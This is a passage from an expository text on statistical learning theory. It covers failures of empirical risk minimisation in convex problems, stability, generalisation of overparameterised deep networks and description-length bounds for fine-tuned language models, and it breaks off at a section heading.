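*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives a convex problem where ERM can fail. It resembles a survey in which each respondent answers each question with probability one half. The learner looks for a typical set of answers, and the loss is the distance between that set and a respondent's answers, ignoring blanks. Suppose the true answer to every question is 0. With 20 respondents and slightly over a million questions, there is at least a 63 per cent chance that at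 least one question gets no answers. ERM may choose 1 for that question and 0 for the rest, and still have zero training loss. A new respondent answers that question with probability one half, so the risk is one half, while choosing 0 for every question would give a risk of zero.

A different tie-breaking rule would fix this, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a tiny term to the loss that pulls all answers towards 1 and leaves only one minimiser. In a version with infinitely many questions, that minimiser has a risk of at least one half at every sample size, even though always answering 0 has a risk of only 0.01.

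These constructions need infinitely many dimensions, or exponentially many in the sample size n. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced the number to 6n. Its construction uses 2^(d/6) directions in d dimensions, any two of them at least 60 degrees apart, and each example marks a random half of them. At distance 1 from the origin, the loss is 1 in a marked direction and 1/2 in an unmarked one. If n is at most d/6, then with probability above one half, some direction is unmarked by every example in the sample. An ERM that chooses the point at distance 1 in that direction has a training loss of 1/2, the lowest possible. But a new example marks the direction with probability one half, so the risk at that point is 3/4.

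The origin, whose training loss and risk are both 1/2, is another empirical risk minimiser for Feldman's problem, and it solves the problem perfectly. Feldman asked whether the only minimiser could be a bad one when the dimension d grows only in proportion to the sample size n. If bad solutions also had a noticeably lower training loss than good ones, ordinary optimisation methods would easily find the bad ones.

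Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, settled how much data is needed for every ERM to succeed. The table compares this amount with two others, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Requirement | Order of the number of examples | For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some method learns | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Every ERM learns | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
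| Training loss converges uniformly | d/ε² | 10 billion |

In binary classification, the three rows would be nearly the same. Here, uniform convergence needs 100 times as much data as ERM, and ERM may need 10,000 times as much as a better method. Feldman shows that if the loss is bounded but can change arbitrarily fast, ERM can fail at every sample size with just two parameters.

### When every near-minimiser fails

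In February 2026, Burla and Livni answered Feldman's question in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every sample size n, they construct a problem in dimension 6n. On this problem, with probability at least one half, every w whose training loss is within a certain margin of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed positive constant. The margin is of order n^(−3/2), or about one millionth for 10,000 examples. The exact minimiser is unique, so no tie-breaking rule can help.

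In their construction, each example is a random whole number from 1 to 2n, so a sample of n examples misses at least half of the numbers. The training loss is lower when the first 2n parameters record which numbers appeared in the sample. The other 4n parameters work like Feldman's directions. For every possible record, there is a direction that adds nothing to the loss on the recorded numbers but raises it on all the others. A further term lowers the loss when these parameters move in the direction that matches the record. The minimiser therefore does well on the numbers in the sample and badly on the rest, which make up at least half of all new examples.

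The hard part was to make this linking term convex. Burla and Livni explain why the simpler approach of adding a random linear term to Feldman's loss, so that the sampled terms favour a bad solution, cannot work. Linear losses converge uniformly, so the average of these terms over the sample cannot favour a direction that depends on the sample by much more than it does in expectation.

### A small penalty and algorithmic stability

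A small change to the objective makes every problem of this kind learnable. Regularised ERM minimises

> (1/n) Σ f(w, z_i) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the survey, this leaves the answer to a question at 0 if nobody has answered it, because moving away from 0 would add to the penalty and reduce no one's loss.

The general proof uses algorithmic stability. A learner is stable if replacing any one training example has little effect on its loss on any other example, and the effect shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Suppose we replace one example and minimise again, and the solution moves by a distance r. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so at distance r from its minimum, the old objective is at least (λ/2)r² higher. But the two objectives differ in only one of n loss terms, so the new solution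 can be at most 2r/n worse than the old one on the old objective. Hence

> (λ/2) r² ≤ 2r/n, which gives r ≤ 4/(λn).

The loss on any example therefore changes by at most 4/(λn).

This limits overfitting because a fresh example comes from the same distribution as a training example. Swapping the two leaves all the probabilities unchanged and alters the loss by at most 4/(λn), so on average the risk exceeds the training loss by at most that amount. The penalty also has a cost. The regularised solution can have a training loss up to λ/2 higher than that of the best w. Adding the two gives

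> expected excess risk ≤ λ/2 + 4/(λn).

If λ is too large, the learner fits the data poorly, and if λ is too small, the learner is unstable. The bound is smallest at λ = √(8/n), where it also equals √(8/n). For 10,000 examples, the expected excess risk is at most about 0.028, however many parameters w has. Burla and Livni's loss already contains a penalty, but its λ is of order n^(−3/2) rather than 1/√n, which makes it far too weak.

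The penalty resembles the one in structural risk minimisation, but structural risk minimisation relies on a uniform bound on the gap between training error and risk. In the survey, no such bound exists, even among hypotheses very close to zero. A fixed limit on the size of w does not help either, because the right limit depends on the true answers, which the user doesn't know. If they are all 0, the limit would have to shrink to zero as the sample grows, but if the true answer to the first question is 1, it would have to approach 1. Feldman also shows that another common penalty, on the sum of absolute values, fails on some problems.

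Stability is a property of the learner, not of the hypothesis class. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the idea back to Rogers and Wagner, who used it in 1978 to analyse the k-nearest-neighbour method, whose set of possible classifiers is too rich for uniform convergence to apply. They prove that, for bounded losses, a problem is learnable exactly when some stable learner comes ever closer to the minimum training loss as the sample grows. Stability here means that replacing one training example has little effect, on average over the choice of example. So a learnable problem of this kind can always be learned by approximately minimising the training loss, though the learner may have to stop short of the minimum.

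Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest, can also be stopped before it minimises that loss. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), it reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n on every convex problem of this kind. For 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps of one millionth each. Burla and Livni prove that on some problems, training about 10,000 times longer at the same step size leads to a constant excess risk, because the training loss gets too close to its minimum.

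### Which minimiser does the guarantee cover?

A user of binary classification can largely ignore how the software breaks ties, because the guarantee for ERM covers every minimiser. In the problems here, the choice among hypotheses that fit the training data equally well can matter as much as the choice of class. The good and the bad ERM use the same class and have the same training error, but the bad one mislabels 99 per cent of new mail. A proof that a class is learnable does not show that a particular program learns it. A lower training loss isn't always an improvement either. In Burla and Livni's problem with 10,000 examples, solutions within about a millionth of the minimum fail, while the regularised solution, which may be up to 0.014 above it, does well.

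Burla and Livni raise the objection that these problems are contrived, and concede that their theorem shows only that a bad convex problem exists, not that most convex problems are bad. They studied the worst case because regularised ERM, stochastic gradient descent and suitably tuned gradient descent succeed on *every* convex problem, with an amount of data that doesn't depend on the dimension. They wanted to know whether these methods succeed because solutions with a low training loss are usually good. On their problem all such solutions are bad and the methods still work, so the methods must succeed for another reason.

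This reply answers that question convincingly, but it gives little evidence about how often ERM fails in practice. The linking term is unlike the losses people normally use, and no sensible programmer would write the bad ERM for the groups of senders. It is a separate question whether it matters for neural networks which perfect fits the optimiser tends to find, and answering it requires evidence from real training runs.

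### A problem that the axioms do not settle

The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not determine whether any learner exists for a problem called "estimating the maximum". Shai Ben-David and four co-authors published this result in 2019, and *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) explains the problem. An unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. After seeing a sample, the learner must name a finite set of numbers that has nearly the highest possible probability. Returning the sample is not enough, because the distribution may cover far more numbers than the sample contains.

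If all the numbers between 0 and 1 fitted into a numbered list, the learner could return everything on the list up to the last entry that occurs in its sample of n numbers. The next number would lie beyond that entry with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The numbers do not fit into such a list. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, they can be put in an order in which the predecessors of each number do fit into a list. The learner can then find the sample's last number in this order and apply the same method to the list of its predecessors. This misses the next number with probability at most 2/(n + 1). Gödel and Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis. The axioms also allow the set of real numbers to be so large that no learner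 works.

Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objects that the problem is not really undecidable, because no algorithm solves it whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true. The learner described above is a mathematical function but not an algorithm, since it depends on an ordering of the real numbers that nobody can write down.

Taylor notes that the proof also shows that no dimension can characterise learnability for all problems of this general type. This result does not apply to binary classification, because the VC dimension depends only on how H labels finite sets of inputs. If the VC dimension is finite, ERM learns the class however many inputs there are, so the size of the set of real numbers makes no difference.

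Small changes to the task remove this protection. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) considers learners that see only examples with the label 1, must return a member of H and may not use randomness. It describes a class H with VC dimension 2 for which the ZFC axioms do not settle whether such a learner exists. Learnability can also be undecidable in the computer science sense, even for ordinary binary classification. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every class, whether it is learnable.

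## Deep networks that can fit random labels

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with adjustable weights, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the common ReLU units, this function replaces negative sums with zero. The layout of the units, called the architecture, defines a hypothesis class with one hypothesis for every setting of the weights. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from only a few examples.

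Large networks often reach zero training error, and a great many settings of the weights achieve this. Some of these settings predict well on new data, while others are useless.

### The same images with meaningless labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten categories such as cats and ships. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, for networks trained without explicit regularisation.

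| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 89.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

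The networks learned nothing general from the random labels, since guessing among ten categories also gives an error of 90 per cent. They memorised nearly all of the labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Inception networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

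The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that, since optimisation works just as well on random labels as on real ones, a proof that a training method finds a minimum may explain nothing about why the resulting model generalises.

### Why the uniform bound is vacuous

The experiment almost directly measures Rademacher complexity, which is the average agreement between random labels and the hypothesis that fits them best. CIFAR-10 has ten labels instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues infer that the complexity is close to 1, its maximum, for related two-label problems. The Rademacher bound adds this number to the training error, so its upper limit on the risk is above 100 per cent. One random labelling is good evidence because, in a two-label problem, changing one example's label changes the best agreement by at most 2/n, so the result varies little between labellings.

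Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of k numbers each. The network combines the k numbers into one, which puts the inputs in order along a line. Each input has its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that input and stays on for all later ones. Setting the output weights in the same order lets each one correct the prediction for its own input without changing the earlier predictions. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 weights are enough, and every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

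The VC dimension leads to the same conclusion. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, recall that for ReLU networks with W weights in L layers it can be of order WL ln(W/L) and is at most of order WL ln W. For the network with three hidden layers (four layers of weights), both expressions come to roughly 100 million, about 2,000 times the number of training images. These expressions omit constants, so the figure is only an order of magnitude, but even the realizable guarantee is uninformative unless the sample is larger than the VC dimension.

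Yang and colleagues bound the VC dimension of transformers, the architecture of most language models, in which each position in a text can draw on information from earlier positions. The VC dimension is at most of order LW ln(TW), where T is the length of the input, and some transformers nearly reach this bound. For W = 100 million weights, L = 12 layers and T = 1,000 tokens, the expression is about 30 billion, which is 30,000 times the number of images in ImageNet. The theorem applies only to "hard attention", in which each position draws on just the best-matching positions. Real transformers use a smoother rule, for which Yang and colleagues expect the VC dimension to grow even faster.

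These results are consistent with the theorems, because a learner without a guarantee for every distribution may still do well on photographs. But the usual explanation of good performance, that the learner chose from a class too simple to fit noise, does not hold for these networks.

Structural risk minimisation, in which training gives up some fit for simplicity, would be another explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training an Inception network without random cropping of the images or weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network's test error rose only from 11 to 14.3 per cent, so most of its success doesn't depend on these regularisers.

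Training may reach only a small part of the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that if this part were simple in the classical sense, the networks could not have fitted the random labels. Still, training on true labels may lead to a much smaller set of networks than training on random labels. A bound for that smaller set might be useful, even though nobody could describe the set without knowing the distribution.

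### A class with only good classifiers in it

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a problem with this hope too. They first examined bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights instead of their number. When they trained networks on handwritten digits one example at a time, using ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63 per cent, but two prominent bounds grew almost fivefold because the weights moved further from their starting values. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

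They then asked whether any uniform bound could work, whatever hypothesis class was chosen. Given a distribution, a learner and a failure probability δ, one can discard a set of samples with total probability at most δ and keep only the classifiers that the learner returns on the remaining samples. The tightest uniform bound is the largest gap between training error and risk for any of these classifiers on any of the remaining samples, when the discarded set is chosen to make that gap as small as possible.

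In their simplest example, this bound is nearly 100 per cent, although the learner makes almost no mistakes. In an e-mail version of the example, each message has one informative feature, which is +0.02 for spam and −0.02 for legitimate mail. It also has ten million irrelevant features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose squares add up to about 32. The learner is a linear filter that starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on 10,000 messages, which amounts to adding up the features of all the spam messages and subtracting those of the legitimate ones.

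The weight of the informative feature is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, which moves every message's score by 4 in the right direction. For a training message, the irrelevant features add about 32 more, because the weights contain that message's own features, so the training error is zero. For a new message, the irrelevant features add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1. The noise outweighs the 4 points from the informative feature in roughly one message in 25,000.

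If we reverse the sign of every irrelevant feature in the training sample and leave the informative feature and the labels alone, the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the normal distribution is symmetric. But the filter trained on the original sample gives each reversed message a score of about 4 − 32 = −28 in the direction of its correct label, so it gets all of them wrong.

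This makes it impossible to discard the bad samples, because each filter has its own and the same set of samples must be discarded for all filters. If δ is at most 1/4, then with probability at least one half, neither the sample nor its reversal is discarded. The filter trained on such a sample belongs to the pruned class and has a risk of about 0.004 per cent, but its error on the reversed sample is 100 per cent. A uniform bound must be at least as large as the difference.

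Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way to distinguish points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 training points, while its test error kept falling as the training sample grew.

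In these examples, a good filter has a high error on a sample it was not trained on. This gap is harmless, because a user worries about the opposite case, a bad filter with a low error on the sample. A one-sided bound, which only limits how far the risk can exceed the training error, would be tiny here because all the risks are tiny. To use it, however, one would have to know already that every filter in the class is good. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques bound both directions.

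They prove their result only for the linear example and for an infinitely wide network with an unusual activation function, and rely on measurements for the ReLU network. They allow that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. For deep networks in general, they only conjecture that training finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

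Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) write in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that Nagarajan and Kolter prove that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise noise. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which concerns particular examples. The pruned class also contains only classifiers with very low risk.

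### Two ways around the bad samples

The survey by Leroux and colleagues describes one kind of repair. Instead of a fixed class, these bounds use the set of weight settings that training visits on the actual sample, and compare risk with training error only on that sample. The reversed sample then causes no trouble. Most of the bounds have the same form:

> risk − training error ≲ √( (complexity of the visited set + its dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n )

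Researchers measure the complexity of the visited set geometrically, for example by its fractal dimension or by the length of the shortest tree that connects its points. The second term accounts for the set's dependence on the sample, so we can't treat a memorising filter as a class containing only one hypothesis.

Leroux and colleagues call this second term intractable for the optimisers people use in practice. In the linear example, one common version of it is infinite because the filter's weights are an exact function of continuous data. Some recent bounds replace the term with an assumption that changing a few examples has little effect on the path of training. This assumption concerns the learner rather than the hypothesis class, as stability does for convex problems.

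Another repair compares the learned classifier with a simpler surrogate that nobody needs to use. For the filter above, the surrogate keeps the weight of 200 and sets the ten million others to zero. Then

> risk of the filter ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that the two disagree on a new message.

The surrogate has a single weight, so an ordinary uniform bound covers it. It disagrees with the original filter on a new message with probability about 1 in 25,000, because the message's irrelevant features are independent of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter note that a bound for the surrogate alone would not fully explain why the original filter works, and that uniform convergence cannot extend the guarantee from the surrogate to the filter. A separate probability calculation can, but it uses knowledge of the distribution. They conjecture that real networks also split into a simple part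 and a harmless remainder, and suggest that successful bounds for compressed or otherwise modified networks may work by removing the remainder.

### Fitting noise exactly and still predicting well

In the experiments with true labels, most labels are correct, so a perfect fit isn't obviously harmful. Noisy data are a harder test because, if even the best predictor errs on 10 per cent of inputs, a classifier with zero training error has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its risk at every sample size. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this argument to show that no bound on the gap can explain why such a classifier comes close to the best possible risk.

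Linear regression shows how this can still happen. Suppose a user wants to predict how many minutes a reader will spend on a message. The true value is a multiple of one useful feature, which has variance 1, plus random noise. Each message also has ten million irrelevant features, each with variance one millionth. With 10,000 messages, infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly, including the noise. The user chooses the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

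This solution gives the useful feature almost exactly the right weight, because a small weight on a strong feature explains as much as large weights on weak ones. It then fits the noise in each message using the irrelevant features. Their values in each message form a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for any other message, so adding a small multiple of one message's vector to the weights corrects the prediction for that message and hardly changes the others. For a new message, these corrections add up to an error with only a thousandth of the noise variance.

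The table shows the extra error for other numbers of irrelevant features when their total variance stays the same. The extra error is the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, in multiples of the noise variance.

| Irrelevant features | Fits the noise exactly? | Extra error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | no | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | no | 1 |
| 9,900 | no | about 100 |
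| 10,100 | yes | about 100 |
| 20,000 | yes | 1 |
| 100,000 | yes | 0.11 |
| 10,000,000 | yes | 0.001 |

The error peaks where the number of features matches the number of examples and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues made this pattern famous in 2019 as "double descent", although Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to at least 1989. In this example, the error after the peak never falls below that of a user who knew which feature mattered. In other cases it can, when the additional features contain useful information.

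Bartlett and co-authors proved a general theorem about such "benign overfitting" in 2020. Its conditions concern how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions, and the example illustrates them. The directions with large variance must be few compared with the number of examples. The remaining directions must be far more numerous than the examples and have similar variances, or the fingerprints will interfere, as they do with 10,100 features. The total variance of these weak directions must also be small compared with the information the sample provides about the strong ones. If that total were 10,000 instead of 10, the minimum-norm solution would give the useful feature only half its proper weight.

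Litman and Guo (2026) note in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that results of this kind mainly cover linear models and kernel models, which are linear in transformed features. Very wide networks behave like such models under some conditions, but most networks in use also learn new features during training. In the experiment with partly random labels, the test error of ordinary image networks rose steadily with the share of random labels, which also suggests that fitting noise harms them.

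### Why training finds one fit and not another

Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in the regression example if all weights start at zero. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are also a linear combination of those inputs. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a vector at right angles to every training input, which increases the norm of the weights without changing any training prediction. A preference that comes from the training method rather than an explicit penalty is called an implicit bias.

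The starting point matters as much as the method. Suppose the class, the data and the optimiser stay the same, but the weights of the ten million irrelevant features start at random values with a variance of 1. Training still reaches zero error, but it adjusts the weights only along the 10,000 directions of the training inputs, so about 99.9 per cent of the random start remains and adds about 10 to the expected squared error of every prediction.

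For deep networks, it is less clear how much of the bias comes from the optimiser. Wilson cites work by Geiping and colleagues in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. On Wilson's reading, weight settings that fit the data and generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that fit but generalise badly. The bias would then come largely from the architecture. Drawing weights at random is feasible only for small problems, so the experiment does not establish how much the optimiser contributes in large ones.

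### Whether the theory needs replacing

Mikhail Belkin has called for a new theory of induction. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that his guiding principle is to choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. He describes this as "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Under this principle, a larger class has an advantage because it may contain a smoother perfect fit than a smaller class.

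Wilson thinks the right part of the old theory is sufficient. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise the whole class for being able to fit noise, but the description-length bound penalises only the hypothesis the learner returns. The class can therefore be as rich as one likes, provided there is a "soft" preference for some members over others. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but can also fit pure noise.

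The random-label experiment supports Wilson's choice of bound. Describing 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised them usually cannot have a shorter description, and at that length the penalty exceeds 100 percentage points. A network trained on true labels may be far more compressible, and researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds in this way. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues asked that any measure of generalisation distinguish between the two cases, as this bound does.

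Sterkenburg and colleagues object that neither side has explained why the preferred fits are good. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class with a small gap between training error and risk. Belkin and Wilson appeal instead to the simplicity of individual functions, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about these properties, and the properties also depend on how one writes the functions down. They argue that calling the preference "simplicity" presents a substantial assumption about the data as if it were a familiar principle of method.

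The description-length bound is a theorem that answers part of this objection. If a trained network fits well and compresses well, the bound certifies a low risk without assuming that the world is simple. But it gives no reason to expect such a network before training. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the problem. They consider three possible reasons for assuming this. The world may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or the assumption may hold only in particular domains. They find the first too strong to be credible as a general claim and do not commit to any of the three.

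Two proposals from 2026 focus on the course of training instead. Litman and Guo divide the possible changes to a network's training outputs into a "signal channel", along which training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", along which it does not. They prove that error left in the reservoir cannot affect any prediction on new inputs. This result is of limited help with perfect fits, because the exact reservoir contains only error that training has not removed, and a network trained with squared loss that fits every label has no such error left. For noise that the network has fitted, they argue that the effect of a real pattern accumulates steadily over many small batches of examples, whereas the effect of noise partly cancels out. This second argument requires additional assumptions about stability.

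In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) uses stability to bound the gap between training error and risk, tracking how much the predictor changes at each step of training when one example is replaced. But Katende also argues, with a proof sketch based on minimum-norm regression, that some learners fit noisy data exactly and predict well although no small bound of this kind is possible. If this is right, stability explains only some of the cases in which a learner fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well.

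### A guarantee relative to what?

For a deep network, the obvious class for a model-relative guarantee contains every setting of the weights. Its best member may be excellent, but the classical guarantee for this class is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) attributes the inductive bias that makes the network useful to both the choice of class and the optimisation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues that the object of study is now a system made up of the architecture, initial weights, optimiser and data, rather than just a class of functions.

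Nobody has described a class for ordinary deep learning that can be fixed in advance, is small enough for a useful guarantee, and contains the networks training finds. The set of networks that the whole training procedure can produce is too rich if it includes those trained on random labels. Restricting the set to networks trained on typical samples from the true distribution requires knowing that distribution, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples the uniform bound is vacuous even for this smaller class.

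Spelda and Stritecky, in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, look for the restriction inside the trained network. They build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about equally well from the same starting weights. Removing the other weights adapts a general architecture to the facts of one domain, and they argue that these facts justify the result. This fits the view that each inductive inference needs its own assumption, but it doesn't yield the classical guarantee, because the user finds the small network only by training on the data.

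Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the learning procedure must have a bias, even if nobody has stated it. Once the architecture, starting values and optimiser are fixed, the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the whole procedure as they do to any other learner.

They do not think this bias has to rule out any function. In their terms, a restriction bias excludes hypotheses from the class, while a preference bias only ranks them. In their view, networks that can fit anything apparently have no significant restriction bias. The no-free-lunch theorems do not require a restriction bias, since a preference among perfect fits is enough to make a learner succeed on some problems and fail on others. The user of a deep network relies on the same kind of assumption as the user of a spam filter based on single words, but only the spam filter's user can read the list of words and ask whether it suits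 the mail.

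## Language models fine-tuned with very few bits

A description-length bound for a network trained from scratch has to cover every weight. Fine-tuning a language model starts from an already trained network, called the base model. If the base model's training did not involve the fine-tuning sample, the base model can be treated as fixed, and the bound has to cover only the change. When the change can be described in a few thousand bits, the guarantee can be useful even for a model with four billion weights.

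### A prior over hypotheses

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the description-length penalty. Before seeing the data, the user chooses a prior P, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses. Training then produces another distribution, Q, and the user makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) give in *Bound to Disagree*, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

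> average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q favours hypotheses with little probability under P. The bound holds whether or not the user believes the prior, but a badly chosen prior makes it loose.

Drawing hypotheses at random can make the penalty much smaller. Suppose a network has a million weights, and training moves each of them by 0.01. Let P add normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the starting weights, and let Q add the same kind of noise to the trained weights. The divergence is then 5,000, and with 50,000 training images the penalty is about 22 percentage points. The resulting bound is useful only if the network still fits the data with that much noise in its weights.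 In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes bounds to obtain non-vacuous guarantees for randomised networks with many more weights than training examples.

If Q puts all its probability on a single hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). A prior that gives probability 2^(−b) to a hypothesis with a b-bit description therefore gives a divergence of b ln 2, the same penalty as for decision trees. Compressing a trained network shows that it has a high probability under such a prior, and the guarantee then covers a single network rather than one drawn at random from Q.

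Sanae Lotfi and co-authors used this approach for image classifiers in 2022 and for language models in 2024. A language model's usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With 50,000 possible tokens and α = 0.1, the loss can't exceed about 19 bits per token. To keep the description short, they trained only a restricted set of changes to the initial weights. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) object in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that this kind of compression makes the model substantially worse.

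Later methods describe whole pre-trained models more efficiently. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that improve with model size when every model trains once on the same two billion tokens. A larger network therefore doesn't always need a longer description. Describing only the fine-tuning still takes far fewer bits, because the description doesn't include the base model.

### A large teacher and a small update

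*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to a common way of improving a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. For mathematics problems, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming problems it runs the code on a set of tests.

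Their base model is Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. They first train a teacher with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices. Even this update takes too many bits to describe for the bound to be useful.

They then train a student, the same base model with a much smaller update. The student writes answers, and the teacher's probabilities show at every token how the student should change. This method, on-policy distillation, gives the student much more information than a single score for the whole answer. The student's update has only 16 adjustable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. Each number sets the strength of a fixed pattern of changes, which anyone can reconstruct from the base model and a random seed chosen in advance.

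Finally, they round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The list of the five values takes 80 bits, and another 4 bits record which of ten possible roundings they used. The rest of the description records each number's value, using shorter codes for more common values. In the programming task, more than 80 per cent of the numbers round to the same value, which is close to zero, and the whole update takes 3,426 bits.

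The bound holds for every possible update at once, so it doesn't matter how the user found the final one. The teacher's size therefore does not enter the bound, even though the teacher also learned from the sample. Distillation did raise the guaranteed accuracy, which was 15 per cent lower on average when Zhu and colleagues trained the small update directly with rewards.

### The theorem

A language model's answers are random, so its score on the sample depends on both the prompts and the answers it produces. Zhu and colleagues separate these two sources of chance. One can choose a token by drawing a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible token, adding it to the model's score for that token, and picking the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. If the random numbers are drawn in advance, the answer is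 a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the update.

Let m be the number of prompts, n the number of answers per prompt, and C(h) the length of the update h in bits. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update h satisfies

> expected reward ≥ average reward on the sample − Δ (1 + √(1/n)) √( (C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

This is a lower limit because higher rewards are better. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, Δ is 1 and the expected reward is the model's accuracy. The term C(h) ln 2 is the description-length penalty, 2 ln C(h) covers the extra bits needed to mark where the description ends, and ln(2/δ) accounts for the permitted probability of failure.

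The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality once to the choice of prompts and once to the random answers, then adds the two gaps. The second gap is smaller by a factor of √n, so the sum has a factor of 1 + √(1/n). Applying the inequality directly to the average reward for each prompt's n answers avoids this factor, because these averages lie between 0 and 1, are independent across prompts, and reflect the randomness in both prompts and answers.

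Suppose a user has 7,500 prompts and an update of 100 bits. With δ = 0.05, the three terms under the square root are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7, which add up to 82.2. Dividing by 15,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of 7.4 percentage points. With 64 answers per prompt, the factor 1 + √(1/n) raises it to 8.3 points. For an update of a million bits, the penalty is about 680 points before this factor, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that penalty to 10 points would take about 35 million prompts.

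### What the four experiments certify

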